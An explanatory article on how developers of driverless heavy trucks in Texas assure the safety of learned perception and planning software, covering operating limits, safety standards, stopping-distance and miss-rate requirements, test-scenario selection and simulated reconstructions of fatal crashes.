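# Safety assurance of machine-learning perception and planning in driverless heavy trucks

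## What driverless trucks do and why learned software is hard to test

A driverless heavy truck is a tractor-trailer that an automated driving system (ADS) drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel. The ADS is the hardware and software that do the whole driving task. These trucks are Level 4 on the driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineering body, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. They need no human backup, but they drive only within their operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. They usually drive the long highway leg of a freight journey.

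Driving a heavy truck looks easy to automate because it mostly consists of following a known route down a highway, as the robotics writer Paxton observed in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Yet many driverless-truck start-ups failed in the early 2020s. One remaining difficulty is showing that the software is safe enough. Much of it learns its behaviour from data, and developers test it on benchmarks and in simulation long before they trust it on a highway. The central question is how far good results in those tests predict reliability on the road.

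### Where the trucks run at the end of 2026

Most American driverless trucking takes place in Texas, and most of the companies operate on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston. The state requires firms that haul goods without a driver to obtain authorisation. They must also file a plan that tells police and fire crews how to reach their support staff and remove a truck from the road, according to Financial Express in October 2026.

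Aurora, a Pittsburgh-based developer, began regular driverless deliveries on that interstate in spring 2025 and announced them as the first commercial driverless service with heavy trucks on public roads. For a while, an observer sat in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks. Aurora maintained that the observer had no part in the driving. In July 2026 Aurora introduced a second generation, International LT trucks with nobody behind the wheel, according to Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. A roadside-assistance worker rides in the back on some trips. The network then had 10 routes across the southern states.

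Aurora's fleet is still small. Financial Express, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had 30 trucks in October 2026 and a target of 200 by the end of the year. Late that month, the company had built more than 20 more trucks and expected production to reach 20 a week in early December, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. The target looked tight, because growing from about 50 trucks to 200 in nine weeks would require about 17 new trucks a week from the start.

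Kodiak, a Californian company, started at low speed in the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas and New Mexico, where its customers have run trucks with empty cabs since December 2024. The fleet there had 37 trucks on 3 November 2026, according to MicroVision (2026), which supplies Kodiak's long-range lidar. On interstates, Kodiak's trucks still carry a safety driver, a trained person who supervises the system and can take over. The company says it will remove the driver once it completes its safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that the truck is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo* reported that 96% of that argument was "materially complete" at the end of September. By the end of October it was 99%, with driverless runs for IKEA on I-45 due before the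 new year, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese summary of Kodiak's own safety report. These percentages measure how much of the argument Kodiak has finished, not how safe the truck is.

Truck News' *Bot Auto completes humanless commercial truckload delivery* reports that Bot Auto, a Houston start-up with 12 tractors, ran a 231-mile load up I-45 on 29 April 2026 with no safety driver, observer or remote operator. The company called it the first fully "humanless" commercial truckload on the open road. Aurora and Bot Auto can both claim a first because they count the people in the cab differently. A single delivery is also much weaker evidence than a regular service.

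The other American programmes keep a person on board. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, the truck maker's self-driving arm, ran three lanes out of Dallas and Fort Worth with safety drivers in mid-2026 and plans to remove them in the first quarter of 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Volvo Autonomous Solutions to remove safety drivers in Q1 2027*. It buys its driving systems from partners, including Aurora and Waabi of Toronto. Waabi's system has driven Volvo trucks between Dallas and Houston for a freight customer since October, with a person in the driver's seat whom Volvo (2026) calls an observer. Waabi's chief operating officer considers the system ready and was waiting for Volvo to finish validating the truck, according to Nichols's *Waabi COO says company’s autonomous trucks are ready for deployment* (2026). BetaKit's *Waabi’s autonomous trucks are now delivering cement for data centres in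 Texas* reports that Waabi added cement deliveries to a data-centre site in West Texas in December.

PlusAI hauls paid freight in Texas with a safety driver. Torc, owned by Daimler Truck, has driven with no one aboard on a closed course at up to 65 mph and plans to open its first unmanned route, Laredo to Dallas, in 2027, according to Transport Topics' *Torc Lays Out Road Map to Autonomous Truck Launch in 2027*.

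Outside the United States, PlusAI has tested its system on roads in Europe, supplies the European truck groups TRATON and Iveco, and in December 2026 licensed its system to the Japanese operator T2. Einride of Sweden builds electric freight vehicles without cabs. Chinese developers include Pony.ai and Inceptio.

### One moment on the interstate

Suppose a car has broken down in the right-hand lane of an interstate at night with its lights off. A loaded truck is coming up behind it at 65 mph (29 metres a second).

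A driverless truck first senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar. Cameras give detail and colour but need light, and an unlit car beyond the reach of the headlamps may appear as only a few dark pixels. Radar measures the echoes of its own radio waves and works well in rain and fog. Lidar measures reflections of its own laser light, so darkness has little effect on it. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the range of the company's long-range lidar as more than 450 metres, or about 15 seconds of travel at this speed. MicroVision gives "beyond 250 meters" for Kodiak's, which is nearly nine seconds. Those are makers' figures, and a dark car reflects less light than a pale one, so the range for detecting a dark car may be shorter.

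Aurora's long-range lidar also measures relative speed directly. The car is closing at 29 metres a second, which is the truck's own speed, so it must be stationary. But guardrails, bridge pillars and overhead signs close at the same speed, so speed alone cannot distinguish the car from them.

Perception software tells these apart by turning camera, radar and lidar data into a description of the objects and road around the truck. It is the first stage to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Aurora combines deep neural networks with probabilistic state estimation, a statistical method that merges uncertain measurements into a continuously updated estimate of an object's position and speed. Kodiak fuses its sensor data in one large learned model. The truck then uses a detailed map and an estimate of its own position to place the car in a lane. At 300 metres a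 standard lane is only about 0.7 degrees wide, so an error of half a degree in the truck's estimated heading is enough to make a car in the middle of the lane appear to be on the shoulder.

The next step is prediction, which estimates what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. Developers usually train this part on recordings of traffic too. The broken-down car will most likely stay where it is, but someone may get out, and a driver approaching on the left may not leave a gap.

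The planner uses all this to choose the truck's path and speed. It can brake, move left, or slow down and then move left. In Aurora's planner, engineers write the clear rules of the road, such as stopping at a red light, as invariants that the learned planner may not break. Within those rules, the planner learns from the recorded behaviour of expert drivers, so training determines how early and how gently the truck changes lane.

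Vehicle control, which is mostly conventional engineering, turns the chosen path into steering and braking. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, and a delay in an early step leaves less time for every later one. If perception takes three seconds to determine whether the object is a sign, the truck travels 87 metres in that time.

### Rules around learned parts, or one learned whole

A chain like this is modular, so engineers can test each stage separately. They can compare perception's list of objects with a hand-labelled recording, or give the planner a correct list and examine the path it chooses.

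An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one network, trained on whole stretches of driving, that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Proponents argue that hand-designed interfaces between modules discard information. The description "car, stationary, right lane" omits an open door and a flare on the road, which a person would take into account, whereas a network trained as a whole can keep whatever information helps it drive.

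When a single network handles both perception and planning, engineers have no separate perception output to inspect. If the truck brakes late, they cannot easily tell whether the network missed the car or misjudged the gap. Fixed rules are also hard to apply, because "do not drive into a vehicle" requires a list of vehicles. Many designs fall between a single network and separately trained ones, using networks that are trained together but still output a list of objects for checking.

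Aurora calls its mixture of learned models and rules "Verifiable AI" and says that, unlike any other approach, it lets the company examine and validate the system's decisions. The claim to be the only such approach is marketing, but the general point is sound. However, the rules cannot correct perception errors. An invariant applies to perception's description of the road, so if perception wrongly reports an empty lane, a planner that continues at 65 mph breaks no rule. Modularity therefore makes testing easier to organise, but perception, the hardest component, is still learned.

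### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Ordinary testing starts from a specification. For example, a conventional brake monitor might be required to raise a warning within one second if air pressure drops below a stated value. A tester tries pressures on both sides of that value, then reads the code to confirm that every low pressure takes the same branch. If it does, a few passed tests can represent the pressures that weren't tested.

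Nobody can write that requirement for "pedestrian". A standing adult is easy to describe, but the requirement would also have to cover a man crouching by a wheel, a woman carrying a sheet of plywood and a person lying across the lane. Aurora's report arranges pedestrians by posture and position, and says its trucks had met none on public roads near the lying, in-lane end of that range, so the company collected examples on closed tracks. In practice the labelled examples serve as the definition of a pedestrian, and reading through them will not reveal which cases are missing. As an example of a situation that developers might never have thought of, the report gives a truck hauling windmill blades.

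Testers also cannot be sure how a neural network will behave between the inputs they tested. Unlike the brake monitor, it has no branches for a tester to read, because its output comes from a very large number of numerical weights acting together. If it detects a dark car at 200 metres and at 220, it will probably detect one at 210, but this is not guaranteed. Image classifiers can give a different answer when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice.

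Retraining also makes learned software hard to test. If conventional code kept missing shredded tyres, a programmer would patch one function and work out which others depend on it. With a neural network, the team adds pictures of tyres and trains again, which may shift any of the weights. The new version may be better at detecting tyres but slightly worse at detecting motorcyclists at dusk, even though nobody changed anything to do with motorcyclists. For this reason, Aurora keeps labelled footage of real events and runs new versions of its perception software against it. Evidence from driving also becomes less relevant as the system changes. The 500,000 driverless miles that Aurora had counted by October 2026 span a change of hardware generation and no doubt many changes of software.

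Testers therefore rely on a statistic instead of a proof, the software's success rate on a sample of situations. That rate is only as reliable as the sample is representative of real driving. The most dangerous situations matter most, but they are the hardest to represent because they are also among the rarest.

### What a truck adds to the problem

Driverless taxis raise all of these difficulties too, and far more has been written about taxis than about trucks. Trucks are heavier and usually travel faster. A truck at the usual American limit of 80,000 pounds, travelling at 65 mph, carries more than fifty times the kinetic energy of a 2.3-tonne car at 35 mph. It needs more distance to stop, so its perception system has to work at much longer range. A truck also bends where the tractor meets the trailer and swings wide in turns. Its weight changes with every load, so the same brake command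 has different results on different days.

A truck may also cover hundreds of highway miles in which little happens, so its developers learn less per mile than they would in city traffic. Because pedestrians are rare on highways, the perception system has few real examples of the people a collision would harm most.

A driverless taxi with a fault on a city street can often stop where it is and turn on its hazard lights. A truck that did this on an interstate at night would create the same hazard as the stopped vehicle in the earlier example, but it would be larger. The truck's minimal risk condition, the safest stopped state it can reach after a fault or on leaving its ODD, is usually on the shoulder or at an exit, so it has to keep driving to get there. This is why the trucks have duplicated hardware. Aurora lists backup braking, steering, power, sensing, computing and cooling, among other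 systems, and Volvo's truck has backups for six safety-critical systems.

Federal rules require warning triangles on the road around a parked truck, but a driverless truck has nobody on board to set them out. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the American trucking regulator, allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead for five years. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association objected, and the Truck Safety Coalition had already told the agency that an exemption would be "regulatory malpractice".

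### Terms of the trade

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that a system that meets them is safe enough in actual use, so it also tests the requirements themselves. A truck might pass verification by detecting every stationary car at the required distance, even though its developers never wrote a requirement for detecting a mattress on the road. With learned components, the greater risk often comes from what the specification left out. Aurora's report describes verification and validation together as ensuring that capabilities "meet the specifications", which strictly covers only verification.

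Engineers also separate two sources of danger. Functional safety (ISO 26262) covers hazards caused by faults, such as a camera that goes dead. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF (ISO 21448), covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short, as when a working camera cannot pick out a black car on black asphalt. Most of the hazards peculiar to learned software fall under SOTIF.

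The testing vocabulary is easiest to learn on the stopped car.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A short traffic situation, described by its road, actors, movements and conditions, that serves as a test | Dry interstate, night, unlit car in the right lane, truck at 65 mph |
| Edge case | A rare situation, or rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the system may handle badly | The same car on its side, just past the crest of a hill |
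| Coverage | The share of the situations in the ODD that testing has exercised, under a stated way of counting them | How many combinations of lighting, curvature and traffic the tests included |
| Open-loop test | A test that compares the software's output with a recording, without letting that output change what happens next | The planner's path set beside the one a human driver took |
| Closed-loop test | A test in which the truck's actions change the situation it then has to handle | Late braking in a simulator, which leaves less room a moment later |
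| Sensor simulation | Generating artificial camera, lidar or radar data so that perception and planning face the test together | Artificial lidar returns from a black car |
| Safety performance indicator | A measured quantity whose change warns that a safety claim may no longer hold | The rate of hard braking for stationary vehicles |

Safety assurance follows a rough order. Developers first fix the ODD and derive safety requirements from the hazards they can identify inside it. They choose scenarios and measure how much of the ODD these cover, then test perception at highway distances and the planner on the situations it receives from perception. Much of this happens in simulation, so they have to check the simulator against real driving before relying on its results. They then test real trucks on closed tracks, followed by public roads with safety drivers, and calculate how much an accident-free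 record over those miles can prove. The safety case combines all of this into one argument that outsiders can challenge. After launch, the company monitors its safety indicators and decides which software changes to approve. An unexpected problem on the road can send the team back to the requirements.

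## Setting the operating limits and the safety requirements

A truck's safety can only be tested against specific requirements. A developer therefore first has to write down where the truck will drive, in what conditions, and what each part of the system must do there, precisely enough that a test can show when the system falls short.

### From a route to an ODD

Developers usually start by choosing a freight route. Aurora chose Dallas to Houston and put its terminals outside the dense urban areas, which removed much of the difficult street driving. Its staff recorded the roads while driving them manually, and engineers used the recordings to work out what the truck would have to do, including merging, changing lanes, passing through work zones and avoiding debris.

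The ODD that Aurora published just before its 2025 launch covers public roads in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona with speed limits between 25 and 75 mph. It includes night driving, dense traffic and highway work zones marked with cones and barriers. The truck cruises at 65 mph and may reach 75 mph to merge or overtake. Driverless trips could run in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. The ODD includes light to medium rain but excludes icy roads.

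A useful limit is one that a dispatcher or a computer can check. The wind limit nearly meets this standard, but someone must decide where to measure the wind, since an exposed bridge may be much windier than the nearest weather station. The rain limit is harder to check because it gives no rate in millimetres an hour. Aurora describes the permitted weather as conditions "for which we understand how the Aurora Driver will perform", which an outsider cannot check. The list also seems to mix trips with and without a safety driver, because the same document lists driverless operation in bad weather as a plan for later in 2025.

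### Keeping the truck inside its limits

Some operating limits depend on fixed features of the road, so routing software can enforce them. Aurora's software will not drive outside its operational design domain (ODD), and it excludes roads by speed, type and traffic-control device. Weather changes, so it needs other controls. For example, Aurora does not send its trucks out when roads are icy.

On the road, the truck monitors the range and signal quality of its own sensors. If rain or dust obscures a lens, nozzles clean it with compressed air and washer fluid. If that fails, the truck slows down, and in severe cases it moves to a minimal risk condition and alerts a remote specialist. Aurora prefers to stop on frontage roads just off the highway, where a parked truck is less of a hazard than on the shoulder.

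Each of these controls depends on a person or system detecting the condition. A dispatcher works from a forecast, which may miss a bridge deck that freezes while the road on either side is only wet. An ODD that excludes ice therefore adds a requirement that the truck recognise likely ice during a trip, perhaps from air temperature and wheel slip, and leave the highway in time.

### Hazards from faults and from insufficient ability

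After setting the ODD, engineers list the hazards within it. Aurora defines a hazard as a potential source of harm observable at the level of the whole vehicle. For example, a truck failing to slow for a stopped car in its lane is a hazard. A failed camera and a neural network that overlooks dark cars are two possible causes, and they need different treatment.

Under ISO 26262, engineers assume a function has malfunctioned, then rate how severe the harm could be, how often the truck is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how well the people involved could control the outcome. They combine these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A driverless truck has no driver to regain control, so its ratings tend to be high. For loss of braking, the safety goal might be that the truck can still reach a minimal risk condition after any single failure.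 That goal leads to requirements for a second braking system and for how quickly the truck detects that the first has failed.

Under ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that expose the limits of a system that is working properly. Black paint on an unlit road is one example. Engineers can improve the system, add a countermeasure or narrow the operational design domain (ODD). A second identical camera would help if the first had a fault, but it would not help here because both cameras would see equally badly in the dark.

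### The four SOTIF areas

SOTIF analysis sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Aurora gives an example of each.

| | Handled safely | Not handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Known to developers | Area 1: a disabled vehicle on the shoulder | Area 2: an icy road |
| Unknown to developers | Area 4: a helicopter landing on the highway | Area 3: an oversized load, such as windmill blades, that nobody had considered |

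The aim is to move scenarios from Area 3 to Area 1, usually by way of Area 2. Suppose the perception system recognises a truck carrying a windmill blade but treats the overhanging end as empty road. While no developer has thought of this, the scenario is in Area 3. If a safety driver meets such a load, takes over and flags the event, the scenario moves to Area 2. Engineers then write a requirement for overhanging loads, collect examples, retrain the network and test it. If the network passes, the scenario moves to Area 1. Aurora has encountered such loads and reports that its trucks can respond to them.

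Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads instead of teaching them to drive on ice. Limiting exposure this way is a legitimate countermeasure, but the trucks are no safer on ice than before, so the safety claim depends on the reliability of the forecast and the onboard checks.

The helicopter example shows that a scenario is hard to keep in Area 4. Aurora predicts that its software for objects of no particular class would track the helicopter and steer around it. Once engineers have thought of the scenario, they can test that prediction, and the scenario then becomes known. Retraining can also move a scenario out of Area 1, so its classification there applies only to a particular software version.

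### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained models

Neither standard explains in detail how to write requirements for a learned component. In December 2024 ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles that works alongside the older standards. It covers risks from inadequate outputs, systematic errors and hardware errors in AI components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800 and the conventional electronics under ISO 26262. It leaves SOTIF aside because its example, a battery-charge estimator, has no complex sensors. A driverless truck does have them, so it needs all three.

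According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification recommends deriving a model's safety requirements from several sources, including the safety requirements already allocated to it, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and shortcomings found in operation. For the unlit car on the interstate, the input definition would cover distances, lighting, paint colours and viewing angles. A report that a truck in service had failed to detect a trailer would lead to a new requirement.

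The data need requirements too. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes reviewers checking that each data requirement is unambiguous, feasible, verifiable, limited to a single demand, and traceable to a requirement on the AI system. A team might require at least 2,000 stationary vehicles at night, between 200 and 350 metres away, recorded at 300 or more separate places. Without the minimum number of places, 2,000 frames of the same parked car could satisfy a loosely worded requirement. If the examples are missing, the team can trace the requirement back to find which safety claim is weakened.

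*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the specification for assuming that someone has already broken the risk target for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this has not been done for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves until they ask a human to take over. Level 4 trucks have the same problem, so their developers have to derive the error rates themselves.

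### How far ahead the truck must see

The most important number for a highway truck is the distance at which it must notice a stationary object. It has two parts. During the delay *t* between the object coming into view and the brakes taking hold, the truck continues at speed *v* and covers *vt*. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Stopping takes *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, so the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*). Together:

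*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A total delay of 1.5 seconds might consist of 0.7 seconds for sensing and perception, 0.3 for planning and 0.5 for the air brakes to build up force. At 65 mph (29.1 metres a second), the truck covers 43.6 metres in that time. Braking at 3 m/s² takes another 140.7 metres, for a total of about 184 metres. At 2 m/s², braking takes 211.1 metres and the total is about 255 metres. At 75 mph and 2 m/s², the truck needs about 331 metres, which is 30% more distance for 15% more speed.

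The answer depends heavily on *a*, and real trucks can do better than either value. *Effects of Tire Rolling Resistance On Class 8 Tractor-Trailer Stopping Distance* (Lascurain, 2015) measured full-brake stops from 60 mph with an 80,000-pound tractor-trailer on dry and wet concrete. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *Heavy and Overweight Vehicle Brake Testing* (2017) repeated such stops with the brakes on one drive axle disabled. Federal rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require trucks of this type already in service to stop from 20 mph within 40 feet.

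| Condition | Stopping distance | Average deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded truck, dry concrete, from 60 mph | 224–227 ft (68–69 m) | about 5.2 m/s² |
| Loaded truck, wet concrete, from 60 mph | 256–273 ft (78–83 m) | 4.3–4.6 m/s² |
| Loaded truck, one drive axle without brakes, from 60 mph | 309–320 ft (94–98 m) | 3.7–3.8 m/s² |
| Legal minimum in service, from 20 mph | 40 ft (12 m) | about 3.3 m/s² |

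At 5.2 m/s² a truck could stop from 65 mph within about 110 metres of the object coming into view. This assumes a one-second delay, because the measured distances already include brake build-up. It would be a mistake to base the requirement on this figure, because the test trucks had freshly prepared brakes and the concrete had unusually good grip. Stopping distances also vary between trucks. When Lascurain (2021), in *Analysis of Variability in Heavy Truck Braking Systems*, compared 105 tractors with new brakes, 95% of stops from 60 mph fell between 203 and 255 feet, although those tests used an unbraked trailer and so don't transfer directly to ordinary loads. A deceleration of 3 m/s² is a reasonable basis for the hard limit because it is just below the legal minimum for any truck on the road. At 2 m/s² the truck can stop without emergency braking, which is easier on the cargo and on the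 drivers behind.

The formula also shows why ice is outside the ODD. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) gives friction coefficients of 0.70 to 0.80 for dry asphalt and 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. Multiplying the coefficient by gravity gives the maximum deceleration the road allows. At 0.1 that is about 1 m/s², and a truck at 65 mph would need roughly 470 metres to stop, which is more than the range of about 450 metres that Aurora gives for its long-range lidar.

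Papers on truck perception give a range of stopping distances. *SpotNet* (Foucard, Khanna and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Aurora's engineers, puts the stopping distance of a loaded truck in wet or icy conditions at nearly 230 metres and cites FMCSA for the figure. A 2016 version of the agency's page *Long Stopping Distances* gives only "almost two football fields", and that is for good conditions. Two fields are 183 metres long, or 219 with the end zones. In the stopping-distance formula, 230 metres at 65 mph corresponds to braking at about 2.3 m/s², so the figure is reasonable for a wet road but far too short for the worst ice.

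*TruckDrive* (2026), a highway driving dataset, gives a distance of more than 150 to 200 metres at 120 km/h (75 mph), which matches firm braking with no delay. *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Khoche, Pereira Sánchez and colleagues, 2023) argues for more than 300 metres, assuming comfortable braking and a reaction time. The figures differ partly because they assume different speeds, delays and braking.

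The formula can also be solved for the safe speed at a given detection range, which gives the software a specific limit to enforce in poor visibility. If spray cuts the range to 150 metres, a truck that plans to brake at 2 m/s² should travel no faster than about 48 mph.

### Writing requirements for perception and the planner

In the 255-metre case, a further 15 metres is needed so that the truck stops short of the obstacle, which means the car must be detectable at 270 metres. Perception has 0.7 seconds to report the car, during which the truck covers 20 metres, so the report must arrive by the time the car is 250 metres away. A later report may still allow a safe stop, because the truck can brake at 3 m/s² if perception reports the car by 180 metres. Perception therefore has two pass marks, one for reporting by 250 metres, which allows a comfortable stop, and a much stricter one for reporting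 by 180 metres, which is needed for safety.

The allowed miss rate comes from the risk target. Suppose, for illustration, that a company will accept one collision with a stopped vehicle per 100 million miles, and that its trucks encounter a stopped vehicle in their own lane once every 10,000 miles. The trucks will have 10,000 such encounters for each permitted collision, so the chance of a collision per encounter must not exceed 1 in 10,000. If the company assigns half of that risk to perception, the perception system may miss no more than 1 in 20,000 stopped vehicles.

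| Part | Requirement at 65 mph (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Perception, object | Any stationary car or larger vehicle, lit or unlit, day or night, in the correct lane |
| Perception, distance | Report it by 250 m in 99% of encounters |
| Perception, latency | Report it within 0.7 s of a clear view |
| Perception, misses | No more than 1 in 20,000 still unreported at 180 m |
| Planner, braking | Command braking by 240 m unless a lane change is under way |
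| Planner, lane change | Start only if the gap in the next lane will stay open throughout the manoeuvre |
| Planner, following gap | Keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard |

The allowed position error needs as much thought as the distance. Foucard and colleagues argue that at long range the presence of an object matters much more than its exact position, and one of their measures accepts a 10% error in distance. At 250 metres that is 25 metres, which exceeds the 15-metre margin. Sideways errors matter even more, because an error of one lane width can make a car on the shoulder appear to be in the truck's path.

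A truck may need to see farther ahead to change lanes than to stop. If perception and planning take one second, waiting for a gap takes five and the lane change takes six, the truck covers about 350 metres. Foucard and colleagues note that truck drivers often move over for a disabled vehicle long before they would need to brake.

The required following gap is the truck's total stopping distance minus the braking distance of the vehicle ahead. Suppose a truck and the car ahead are both travelling at 65 mph, and the car brakes at 7 m/s². A truck that can brake at 5 m/s² needs a gap of about 68 metres, or 2.3 seconds. If the planner assumes only 3 m/s², the gap grows to 124 metres. The developer has to either rely on hard braking or accept a gap that other drivers will keep moving into in busy traffic.

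### How requirements go wrong

A requirement that names cars, pedestrians and tyres does not cover a sofa. Developers can guard against hazards that nobody imagined by requiring the system to report anything in the lane above a certain size, regardless of its class. This leads to false alarms, and a truck that brakes hard for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam may cause a crash behind it, so a second requirement must limit unnecessary braking.

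No test can show that a truck has failed a vague requirement such as "detect debris in good time." An exact limit can also be inadequate if it applies only to an average. Suppose matte black cars make up 1% of stopped vehicles and perception misses 1 in 200 of them. If it misses no other stopped vehicles, it meets an average limit of 1 miss in 20,000 encounters while missing black cars a hundred times as often as that limit. The requirements should therefore set separate limits for the difficult groups.

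A company can also waive a requirement it fails to meet. At Aurora, a board of senior leaders can decide to fix, reduce or accept the resulting risk. Some process like this is unavoidable, but outsiders would need to see the list of accepted risks to judge the result.

It is easy to make the mistake of splitting a risk budget between parts as if they failed independently when they can fail together. Suppose the camera and the lidar each miss 1 stopped car in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same car once in 10,000 encounters. But if 1 car in 1,000 is so hard to detect that both always miss it, and their other misses are independent, both miss the same car about once in 900 encounters. That is roughly eleven times the rate calculated by assuming full independence, even though each sensor still misses 1 car in 100.

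Some cars are hard for both lidar and cameras to detect. Foucard and colleagues note that lidar can largely fail to detect dark surfaces such as a black car, and that long-range perception has to rely strongly on images. A black car without lights is also hard for a camera to see at night. Aurora considers it very unlikely that a single cause would disable both a component and its backup. That is plausible for separate steering, braking and power systems, but the assumption does not extend to two neural networks trained on the same drives. It is safer to set the limit for the pair and count the encounters in which both miss the object.

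Rain lengthens a truck's stopping distance, and spray shortens its detection range. A truck may therefore pass a dry braking test and a clear-weather perception test and still be unable to stop in time on a wet night. The requirement has to combine the detection range in spray with the stopping distance on a wet road, at the speed the truck would be driving.

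## Choosing test scenarios and measuring coverage

A requirement such as "report any stationary car by 250 metres, day or night" applies to an unlimited number of situations. A developer can test only some of them, and the choice largely determines what a pass means. For example, a thousand correct stops on a dry, straight road are very little evidence that a truck will stop correctly on a wet curve.

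### Where scenarios come from

The cheapest source of test scenarios is the developer's own driving. At Aurora, safety drivers flag events that could improve the software, the system flags others automatically, and engineers rebuild these events in simulation. They also replay the moments when a driver took over, to see what the truck would have done without the takeover. Recorded events are realistic, but they include only situations the trucks have encountered.

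Engineers can also vary the recordings. If a car cut in 30 metres ahead of the truck, they rerun the event with gaps of 20 and 10 metres to learn whether the truck passed the test by a wide or narrow margin. If they change a recording too much, they produce traffic that no real driver would create.

Crash databases supply situations that a test fleet may never meet. *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 37 situations that precede crashes, such as a vehicle ahead stopping or another vehicle changing lanes. The list covers about 5.9 million police-reported crashes, all involving at least one light vehicle, so it excludes crashes such as a truck overturning alone on a ramp. *Heavy truck crash avoidance needs and countermeasure profiles* uses 37 scenarios for crashes involving at least one vehicle over 10,000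 pounds, which suits a truck developer better, although its crash figures date from 2004 to 2008.

Experts add scenarios by working through the system's known weaknesses, as in SOTIF analysis, and software can also generate scenarios. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to turn crash reports into runnable simulations. When the report for a T-junction crash mentioned brake failure, the pipeline made the car enter the junction instead of stopping, as traffic normally would.

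Crashes involving driverless trucks would be the most relevant source of test scenarios, but there are very few. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025, of which only 37 involved heavy vehicles. In 97% of the 446 rear-end crashes involving light automated vehicles, the other vehicle ran into the automated one. Most of this driving was on city streets, so the figure does not transfer directly to highways, but it suggests that a scenario library drawn from human errors should also include a driver behind the truck who reacts too late when it brakes.

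### Common, rare and unseen events

Aurora sorts scenarios by how often its trucks encounter them. It turns common events directly into simulations, and it rebuilds rare events and varies them. For possible events that its trucks have never encountered, it generates scenarios from NHTSA's list.

Aurora's *Getting Ready for Driverless Operations* says the company deliberately over-represents rare and unseen events. This is a sensible use of computing time, but the pass rate no longer estimates reliability on the road. Suppose a truck passes all 1,000 common scenarios in a test suite and fails 90 of the 9,000 rare ones, for a pass rate of 99.1%. If rare events make up 1 in 10,000 events on the road, the truck will fail about once in a million events. If they make up 1 in 100, it will fail about once in 10,000. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so estimating reliability also requires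 measuring how often rare events happen on the road.

Some of Aurora's hardest scenarios are its "imminent collision" tests, in which a collision is likely through no fault of the truck. Engineers create thousands of variations from NHTSA's crash types. Some of these collisions may be unavoidable, so "no collision" cannot be the pass mark for every test. Aurora's standard is "reasonable maneuvers", but its account gives no pass rate and no rule for deciding which collisions the truck should have avoided.

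Testing should cover ordinary driving as well as rare events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

### Aurora's reconstruction of fatal crashes

Aurora has also tested its software on real crashes recreated in simulation. *Preventing fatal collisions* (Beuse, 2023) describes how the company collected data on fatal collisions involving human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022, then simulated each one with the Aurora Driver in place of the vehicle that had started it. The company looked at 32 crashes and judged 29 relevant to its operations, according to Axios' *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). In simulation,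 its software avoided all 29. Engineers then varied speeds and positions, and Beuse reports "consistently strong performance" without giving figures.

This test is useful because a failure would have been alarming. But a perfect score is much weaker evidence of overall safety than it seems, mainly because the sample consists of crashes in which a human driver made a fatal mistake. Software that does not get tired or look at a phone should avoid many of these crashes almost by design. The sample leaves out every situation that human drivers handled safely but the software might not have.

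Suppose human drivers approach a stopped vehicle a million times and have 10 fatal collisions, and the software avoids all 10 when tested on reconstructions of them. If it would cause fatal collisions in 20 of the other 999,990 encounters, it would have twice as many as the human drivers and still score 100% on the test. Finding those 20 requires testing ordinary encounters as well.

The records contain little detail. Aurora's *Preventing Fatal Collisions* (2024), which covers a similar exercise with 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California, states that its simulations used and varied details from police reports and may differ from the original crashes. A police report rarely gives each vehicle's speed second by second, so an engineer has to assume the missing values. At 65 mph, assuming that a stopped car came into view one second earlier gives the truck another 29 metres to brake.

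The California exercise also put the software in the place of vehicles that had to react to someone else's mistake. Aurora concluded that its system "would not have caused" any of the fatal collisions, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them all. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior*, from the robotaxi company Waymo, separates the roles more clearly. It covers 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulates 52 vehicles that initiated a crash and 39 that responded to one. The responding role is a harder test because the software must avoid a crash that another driver initiated.

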